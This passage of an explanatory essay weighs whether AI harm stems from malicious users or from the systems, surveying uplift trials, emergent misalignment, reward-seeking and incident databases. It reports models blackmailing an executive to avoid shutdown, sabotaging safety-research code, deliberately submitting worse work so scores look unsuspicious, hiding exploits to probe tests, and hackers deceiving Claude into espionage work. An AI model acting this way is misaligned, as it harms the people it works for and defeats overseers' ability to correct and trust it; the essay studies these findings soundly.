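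In the best-known recent trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group could use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In that group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without AI.

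This is less reassuring than it sounds, because only nine people in the whole trial succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the tasks and tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

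It also shows that a model's high test scores do not guarantee that it will be useful to a beginner. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet the novices who could consult o3 in the laboratory mostly failed, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

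AI helps much more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The participants, 10 from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from technical ones, used models of about the same age as those in the laboratory trial. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so a more skilled user could probably have got better results from them.

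The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, includes a similar finding about written plans. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. A feasible plan is a real step towards a weapon, but most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed at the practical work.

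*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials. In it, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without help from an unreleased model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The model made a material difference only to the radiological plans. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for Amazon, report that the developers then changed the model and that it no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are expert guesses about what would have worked.

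Reflection, an AI developer, ran a much smaller trial before releasing its model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes ten novices who planned with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. The groups did not differ significantly, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. But comparing two AI models can't show this, because both might help equally. The trial needed a third group that worked without AI.

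### How quickly the results go out of date

Trials of computer hacking show how quickly such results can go out of date. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benefits were mostly too small or uncertain to be statistically significant, and hardly anyone completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Refusals contributed to some extent, since the AI turned down at least one request from half of the people using it.

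A few months later, some of the same researchers gave the challenges to newer models running in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The people running it gave simple instructions that needed no real knowledge of hacking. The targets had nobody defending them, and defenders can use AI too, so this doesn't mean that a beginner can now break into a well-protected company. But the earlier trial had measured how well people could use a chatbot's advice, and with an agent they only had to say what they wanted, as the participants with the dial had done.

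In biology, the strongest evidence about newer models comes from their developers rather than from public laboratory trials. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic wrote that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Both models are much more capable than the ones Hong and colleagues tested. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but these are at an early stage.

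### Volunteers and real attackers

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials about what makes such trials hard to interpret. Models change during a trial, as when two new ones came out during Hong and colleagues' eight-week study. The comparison is also unstable, because AI is becoming part of the ordinary tools that people without special access use. And volunteers may have little in common with the people governments worry about.

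That last problem is the most serious for the argument about wickedness. A volunteer in Hong's trial worked alone for four hours a day, obeyed the rules and stopped at the end of the summer. A committed criminal might keep trying for years, steal what he needed or recruit someone with a biology degree. Gupta and colleagues gave their participants a page about an imaginary attacker's life and motives to help them take his point of view. But a student pretending to be a fanatic will probably give up sooner than a real one, and is less likely to make a fanatic's mistakes.

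Uplift trials also can't show how many people would want to use the extra ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of Hong's trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would only double. They may have reasoned that most people who gained the ability would never use it, in which case character would still prevent much harm.

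None of these trials tested whether AI does harm that nobody asked for, because the researchers always supplied the goal. Köbis and colleagues' tax study comes closest, since some participants asked for honesty. When they did, GPT-4 declared the whole income 94% of the time, compared with 90% for human assistants. But GPT-4 received no reward for cheating, whereas the booking agent that cancelled strangers' appointments had learned to do so because its training rewarded the results.

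## Experiments on models whose users asked for nothing harmful

If AI is dangerous only when malicious people use it, a model should do no serious harm when its user wants none. Researchers have tested this by giving models innocent questions or ordinary business tasks and recording whether they do anything harmful that nobody asked for.

### One bad habit and its side effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which later appeared in Nature. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user requests ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole and doesn't mention it. They then asked the retrained model about matters unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions of this kind, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave almost no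 such answers. Some of the misaligned answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to a user who was merely bored.

When training on one narrow fault makes a model behave badly on unrelated matters, researchers call it emergent misalignment. The most informative part of the study is a control in which Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same insecure code, but had the user in each example say he needed it for a class on computer security. That copy did not behave badly elsewhere, so practice in writing bad code can't have caused the problem by itself. In the original examples the assistant was betraying someone who trusted it, and the model seems to have generalised from the betrayal.

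The 20% figure overstates the effect, because the rate was lower on a wider set of questions. The rate also varies between models, and in the *Nature* version it reached about 50% for the worst affected. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven. It reports that a model's internal activity on a question, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards. The insecure code may therefore have brought out tendencies that were already there.

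No user in this experiment wanted harm, but the researchers had deliberately trained the model on sabotage, so someone who thinks all the danger comes from people can blame whoever chose the examples. That reply is harder to make about *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by trial and error on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. A developer with flawed tests could produce something similar by accident, although here the researchers had supplied the cheats.

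They also found a partial remedy, consistent with Betley's control. When they told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable, it cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by at least three quarters.

Good habits also spread. When OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness into a model's ordinary training, the model did better on tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful advice, even when the added examples all came from a single domain. A developer can therefore use the mechanism behind emergent misalignment to its advantage, provided it knows which habits the model is learning.

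### Blackmail in a fictional office

Aengus Lynch and colleagues changed the models' situation rather than their training. For *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025, they gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email. In the best-known scenario, they instructed the model to advance American industrial competitiveness. It could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. Nobody suggested using the affair against him, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

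The researchers then varied the causes. Models still resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but had no particular goal to protect. In a related scenario, some leaked confidential documents when the firm's new direction conflicted with their goal, even though nobody was going to replace them. When there was neither a conflict nor a threat of replacement, the misconduct almost disappeared. Instructions forbidding such conduct reduced it but did not eliminate it.

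If we take the results at face value, they belong with the shop's complaints agent, as harm that a well-meaning user would not have prevented. Critics doubt this reading because the scenario resembles a thriller. The model finds a secret, a deadline and an email account, with little else around them, and a system that is good at continuing stories may just be continuing this one. Lynch and colleagues conceded much of this. They said that they had deliberately closed off gentler options, that putting the key facts so close together might have encouraged the model to use them, and that they knew of no such case in real use.

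In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticized research on scheming AI more broadly. They compared it to the experiments of the 1960s and 1970s that tried to teach apes language, and found the same weaknesses: researchers relied too much on anecdotes, used too few control conditions, and described behavior in terms that assumed the intentions they were trying to establish. The blackmail study does have control conditions, but they can't settle whether the model was playing a part, because removing the threat to the model also removes a fictional character's reason to resort to blackmail.

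In Lynch's experiments, Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real and sometimes that it was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it called the situation real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it called it a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved because it recognized the scenario as fictional. It doesn't rule out role-play, since a model playing a character who believes the situation is real could also write that it is real.

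Whether an agent is playing a blackmailer or "means" it might not matter much to the victim, because an agent with a working email account sends the same message either way. The objection is stronger as a point about frequency. If only a scene this theatrical triggers the behaviour, it will be rare in ordinary offices, and the 96% figure doesn't show how often it would happen there.

Newer models do better on these tests, but they also recognise tests more often. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in them but frequently remarked that someone was probably testing it. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, some of the misconduct returned, mostly at lower rates than in earlier models. The improvement was probably real but smaller than the scores suggested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief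 Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the later GPT-5.5, which met a conflict between what its user wanted and what would score well, treated it as a test, and sided with the user.

Role-play is a less convincing explanation when a model misbehaves in routine work. Højmark and colleagues collect several cases from 2026. A model in Anthropic's Claude Mythos line got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. METR recorded a higher rate of cheating for Sol than for any other public model evaluated with the same software. These cases also came from evaluations, and the damage was no worse than a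 false score, but nobody had staged an affair or threatened to replace the model.

### Pleasing the grader

Models may cheat in this way because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores each attempt. A model can earn high scores by doing the task well or by working out what the grader rewards and producing that. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second strategy reward-seeking.

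Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026), a note by the researcher who supervised the project, explains the difference with examples. In a well-known experiment, an AI system playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. It was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader. A language model, by contrast, might consider faking test results, predict that the grader would notice, and do the work properly. It would be reward-seeking without hacking anything, and it would behave well only as long as it expected somebody to check.

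Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model that seeks reward usually behaves like one that tries to do what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart in three steps, by changing what a model had learned about its grader.

1. They generated thousands of fictitious articles, memos and transcripts set in a world where the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
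2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the instructions instead. But a capable model might not believe it there, or might recognise the experiment and give the answer it thought they wanted.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its programming job only by using it.

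| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so it did not learn to lie from them. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In both columns of the table, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so a model loyal to its developer would have shown the reverse pattern. The same thing happened in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to a regulator.

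A longer series of tests used matters of taste in programming, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks. The documents described the preferences of the grader, OpenAI's leadership and ordinary users, as well as the requirements of an invented European law on the clarity of code. The late versions of o3 sided with the grader more strongly than the early ones, on average across 14 kinds of task. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed much less between the early and late versions. This is good evidence that the late versions were not simply more suggestible.

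To check the method, the researchers trained separate models, each to please a known party, and tested whether the method could identify that party. It mostly could, but it had trouble with the model trained to please users. They also tried the method on models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on programming tests. For one programming habit, training to cheat raised the shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

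The clearest weakness is that the rise over time comes from one training run of one model family, on short programming tasks. OpenAI also gives its models safety training before release, so the promise-breaking rates don't apply to the o3 that the public used. The fictitious documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody measured.

An independent attempt to repeat the result, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. This was one person's project on a training course. Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to get their own set-up working, had also warned that a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents were poorly tuned. This ambiguity is a drawback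 because it makes the method hard to refute. Still, the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that every developer's training has the same effect. Meinke makes a much bolder claim, that models now fairly generally seek reward.

Other researchers are trying to work out when training will favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

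Training on more kinds of task may favor reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards, over tricks that work on only one kind. If all of a developer's 10,000 training attempts involve one kind of task, a trick specific to that task has 10,000 chances to earn a reward, as many as reward-seeking has. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 kinds, each trick has only 100 chances, while reward-seeking still has 10,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

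If the hypothesis is right, it poses a problem for developers, because varied training is also the usual fix for goals that fit only the training cases. Moving the coin during training would have corrected Langosco's game-playing agent, but it would not expose a model that has learned to pursue the score, since that model would fetch the coin wherever it was.

### Whether models copy bad conduct from human writing

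Human wickedness could still explain these results, because a model that behaves badly may only be repeating what people wrote. Language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, in a stage called pretraining. That writing contains many examples of blackmail and betrayal, many of them in stories about machines that turn on their makers.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea directly by pretraining four small models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

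The researchers then described thousands of situations to each model and offered it two actions in each. In one situation, the model is designing its own successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in the first column of results below, but not those in the second.

| What the model had read about AI | Chose the misaligned action, situations drawn from articles | Chose the misaligned action, situations drawn from textbooks |
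|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues call it self-fulfilling misalignment when a model trained on text about AI behaving badly goes on to behave badly itself. Their evidence is mixed. A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the misaligned one half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The added documents about bad AI made no difference in the textbook situations. The filtered model's results are better evidence, since removing talk of AI cut misaligned choices by nearly a third in the article situations and by almost half in the textbook ones. The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations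 those documents had not covered.

All four models then received the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still did better than the ordinary one, choosing the misaligned action 9% of the time against 34% when both had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. But the model trained on extra documents about bad AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. When they instead added such documents near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted.

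These were small models that answered multiple-choice questions and could not have run a company's email. The researchers also lacked the resources to repeat each run to see how much the results varied by chance. A more important limit for the argument about wickedness is that the filter removed writing about AI and sinister non-human minds, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but was not aimed at writing about human murderers, swindlers and tyrants. The study therefore shows that models pick up expectations about how an AI behaves, but not how much they learn from writing about human crime.

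*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supplies some evidence on that question. OpenAI researchers looked inside models that had become misaligned after narrow training and found a pattern of internal activity that was strongest on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehavior. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to realign a misaligned model. It looks as though pretraining taught the model to imitate many characters, including villains, and training on a few thousand pieces of sabotaged code then led it to act as a villain.

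### How much text and training each explain

Training text cannot explain the main result about o3. The early and late versions came from the same run and had previously been trained on the same text, yet the difference in promise-breaking grew from 16 to 78 points. Something must have changed during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues examined several more mundane explanations, such as the late version's greater ability to absorb documents, but none accounted for the increase. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the differences among Tice's four models, because none of them underwent it.

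Human writing and the training process both contribute, probably at different points. What a model reads can lead to its first few attempts at cheating, and a flawed score can then turn them into a habit. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group behind Tice's study, describes a pattern in which reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already tends to do. The booking agent's shortcut likewise spread only because the first version sometimes tried it.

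The relative influence of text and training differs from case to case. Text probably explains most of the blackmail, since stories about threatened machines are common and nobody is likely to have rewarded a model for blackmailing executives. This is an inference, because Lynch and colleagues did not compare models that had learned from different text. Emergent misalignment requires both: the model learns a character from text, and narrow training brings it out. Training better explains cheating on programming tests. Models may have learned about cheating from text, but novels about treacherous computers say little about hidden unit tests, and cheating on the tests directly earns reward during training.

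Meinke also applies the training explanation to the break-in at Hugging Face. He argues that no training had rewarded an attack on that site, and that the agents arrived at it by pursuing a high score. If he is right, the behaviour can spread well beyond the tasks in which models learned it, but we cannot establish what happened in a real intrusion from programming exercises.

The popular argument predicts that harm comes from the people who use the tool, but in these experiments the person giving instructions was innocent. The argument would therefore gain little even if every bad act by a model turned out to imitate human writing. A swindler whose memoirs ended up in the training data may have helped cause what a model does decades later, but he didn't choose it, and the prospect of punishing him would not prevent it. Much of the writing that Tice's filter removed was also not wicked. It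 included work by safety researchers who were describing misbehaviour in order to prevent it.

The practical lesson is more hopeful, because developers choose both the training data and the rewards. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the scores of Tice's models on general tests of ability by two to four percentage points, and adding them only late in pretraining still gave most of the benefit. The documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* warns that a character established early in training may not stay stable under reinforcement learning. It also suggests that developers might preserve good motives even where the rewards are flawed, since rewards constrain a model's actions more tightly than its motives. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so their experiment can't show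 whether a model with a good start would keep its promises after reinforcement learning like o3's.

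## Recorded misuse, and counts of harm by cause

Researchers designed those experiments with innocent users. Some real users are malicious, and since 2025 AI companies and governments have published detailed accounts of the worst of them. Other researchers have tried to count how much of the harm from AI comes from such people and how much from the systems.

### Spies and extortionists

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered hackers using Claude to break into organisations, and concluded that they worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of break-ins. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did 80 to 90% of the practical work. In one example, Claude worked for one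 to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Claude mainly supplied labour. The hackers relied mostly on standard, freely available tools, which a large enough team of skilled people could have used the same way. Claude also hindered the hackers by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them. They had to check its results, which may have spared some of the targets.

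This was clearly misuse. Well-meaning users would not have attacked anyone, and a system that did exactly what these users wanted would have helped them more. The hackers did have to lie to Claude about who they were and what the work was for, because its developer had trained it to refuse requests to help with attacks. Human accomplices would probably have been harder to fool, since they would have known who was paying them.

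A year later the same way of working had spread to every kind of attacker Anthropic investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and lists suspected state groups, criminals after money, sellers of spyware, propaganda institutions and people with political grievances. One Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

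Russian spies broke into foreign networks long before they had AI. Defenders could slow them down by learning to recognise their tools, because the spies then had to write new ones. This group's AI agents rewrote the tools automatically, which shifted much of the work onto the defenders.

The criminals included suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records. In another theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic points out that such criminals searched the internet for weak targets before AI, but now do more damage and work faster.

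According to Anthropic, individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) also questions the old assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous he is. In these cases the gains also went to people with very little power, and nobody used Anthropic's most capable models for an attack. This differs from the popular argument, on which wicked people seek power and so end up directing the most capable systems. Excluding known criminals from AI services would not have been enough, because one attacker stole a victim's access to an AI service and used it for about three weeks against other organisations.

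Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. Its investigators were looking for misuse, and it chose these cases because they were new or striking. The cases establish that wicked people use AI for serious crimes, but they can't show what proportion of AI's harm these people cause.

### Official warnings

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he blamed weaknesses in software that people had tolerated for far too long and that attackers could now find on an enormous scale. He did not think AI had created new ways to attack. Software companies were finding and fixing many more weaknesses, but experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more.

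Three weeks later NCSC did report an increase in attacks, which it had observed since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* warned organisations about attackers using AI agents. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools could do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the agency judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want.

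The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes largely automated campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs the bureau to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI named no suspects and announced no arrests, which fits the very low arrest rates for online crime.

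ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary, notes that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks. Many of the attackers use a free program that its makers released in July for testing an organisation's own defences. Attackers were abusing it within weeks. The program disappeared from GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 8 October, but other people already had copies. A count between June and late November found 8,427 exposed control panels for the program, of which 7,596 first appeared after its removal. Some of these panels belong to legitimate testers.

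These warnings support the view that people are behind the attacks, but they don't show that AI adds no danger, since in Becker's model crime can increase when it becomes easier to commit. Horne's complaint about tolerated weaknesses points to carelessness as well as malice, because a company may leave a known hole in its software for years before a thief uses it. If AI helped the thief find the hole, anyone recording a single cause for the theft would have to choose between the company's carelessness, the thief's malice and the AI's help.

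### Fraud and sexual images

Espionage makes up a small part of recorded misuse. The main public record of harm from AI is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that collects news reports and combines those about the same event into one entry. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that uses a language model to sort about 1,600 of these entries. Malicious use is the largest category, and the vast majority of its cases are fraud, scams or the manipulation of particular people. The initiative found that the share of such cases among each year's incidents clearly rose between 2021 and 2025.

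The subcategory for fraud also includes humiliating and sexual images. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, discusses these separately and writes that the victims of sexual deepfakes are overwhelmingly women and girls. Image generators had existed since about 2017, and people could fake photographs by hand long before that, but incidents surged when apps that create nude images became widely available and people with a grudge no longer needed any skill to make them.

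Fraudsters courted lonely people for their money long before AI, and Anthropic's investigators have now found a network of fake dating apps designed for this purpose. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reports that incidents involving malicious users have risen eightfold since 2022, more than any other kind. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that closer attention from journalists accounts for part of the overall rise in incidents. But more attention alone would not explain why reports of discrimination and misinformation fell in 2025.

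### Counting the risks that authors describe

For *The AI Risk Repository* (2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT, collected 1,725 descriptions of AI risks from 74 documents, mostly academic papers and reports. For each description with enough detail, they recorded whether its author attributed the risk to an AI system or to people, whether the outcome was intended, and when it would occur.

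| What the researchers recorded | First answer | Second answer | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An AI system: 42% | People: 38% | 21% |
| Intention | Intended: 35% | Unintended: 35% | about 30% |
| Timing | Before release: 13% | After release: 62% | 25% |

Either side of the dispute could quote this table, but its percentages measure what authors write about. The narrow lead of 42% is therefore weaker support for those who fear the machine than it appears. If twenty papers warn about the same danger, it may be counted twenty times, and a danger that nobody has thought of isn't counted at all. An author who wants a complete list will also give each kind of risk its own entry, however likely it is, so plagiarism and pandemics can each take up one line.

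The shares can change even when nothing has happened in the world. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) added about 200 risk categories from nine new documents. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not record how likely or severe any of the risks is.

Slattery and colleagues call an outcome "intended" if it can be expected from pursuing a goal, and the goal may be an AI system's. If an agent deliberately hid unanswered complaints to raise its score, they could count the result as intended even though everyone at the shop was horrified. The 35% is therefore not an estimate of how much risk comes from human malice.

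### Counting real incidents

Hoffmann used more than 200 entries on real events in the AI Incident Database to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm. Only the first three in the table are intentional.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that create nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user does harm against the developer's wishes | Members of an online forum faked celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
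| Attack on an AI system | An outsider interferes with the system | Researchers found flaws that could steer a Tesla into oncoming traffic |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or produces biased results | An Arkansas program miscalculated home care for more than 19% of the disabled people it covered |
| Failure of human oversight | People fail to correct the system | Software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, human reviewers rejected over half of these, and Britain cancelled thousands of visas |
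| Integration harm | A working system does harm in the wrong setting | Starbucks's scheduling software left staff with unpredictable hours and pay |

Her categories don't match the division between wicked people and faulty machines. Harm by design includes military weapons, even when soldiers use them lawfully, so intentional harm isn't always wicked. In both integration harm and structural harm, the system works and nobody wants the damage, but a single company can cause integration harm without pressure from competitors.

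Hoffmann then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by mechanism, and some involved more than one. AI failure was the most common, contributing to 89. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm, because nobody knew which system was involved. Most of the incidents were unintentional.

The recorded failures count against the claim that AI is dangerous only in wicked hands, because they were often serious. They include lost home care, fatal crashes involving driver-assistance systems and at least eleven entries about wrongful arrests. However, they give little support to fears of misaligned AI. Hoffmann defines AI failure as error, malfunction, declining performance or bias, and most of her examples involve systems that did their job badly, with few that competently pursued the wrong goal.

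The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses the same database but gives somewhat different results. The Initiative reports that about half of all incidents were intentional, and an earlier version of the tracker put the figure at 51%. The intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and so did the share attributed to people rather than AI.

The disagreement may be small, since "most" can mean anything above half, but the methods differ in ways that would affect the result. Hoffmann treated doubtful cases as unintentional unless she had evidence of intent, because outsiders rarely know what a company considered before it released a product. She also regards intention as a spectrum, with reckless disregard of an obvious danger somewhere between an accident and a plan. A language model that has to choose one label may call the same case intentional.

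### What researchers and the public fear

Surveys measure concern, not events, and small changes in wording can affect their results too. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. False information, including deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. None of the five highest-ranked scenarios was about an AI system pursuing its own goals.

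But the researchers were also worried about losing control of AI. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned them different questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% when the question was about advances in AI generally, and 10% when it was about people's inability to control advanced AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates by making that cause easier to imagine.

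The surveys also fit almost any view of the dispute. A researcher can consider deepfakes more pressing and still think uncontrolled AI would be worse. Some of the people who told pollsters in September 2026 that AI might threaten humanity's survival may have been thinking of terrorists using AI, and others of a machine that nobody controlled.

### How a coding rule decides the answer

The share of AI incidents attributed to people can depend heavily on the rule for assigning a cause. Suppose a database contains ten incidents: four deepfake scams, three cases in which a chatbot gave someone false advice, two in which police officers trusted a face-recognition match and arrested the wrong person, and one in which an AI agent deleted a company's data. Three researchers agree on these facts, and each calculates the share of incidents that people caused.

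| Question the researcher asks | Four scams | Three cases of false advice | Two wrongful arrests | One deletion | Share caused by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the harm? | Scammer | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | 40% |
| Who acted last, leaving the victims aside? | Scammer | Chatbot | Officer | Agent | 60% |
| Could a person have prevented it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

None of the researchers has made a mistake. The first is counting malice. The third can always find someone who could have done more, such as a developer who could have tested the chatbot longer or a manager who could have backed up the data. Hiltzik's principle that nothing AI does happens entirely on its own would also give 100% here, however badly the systems behaved.

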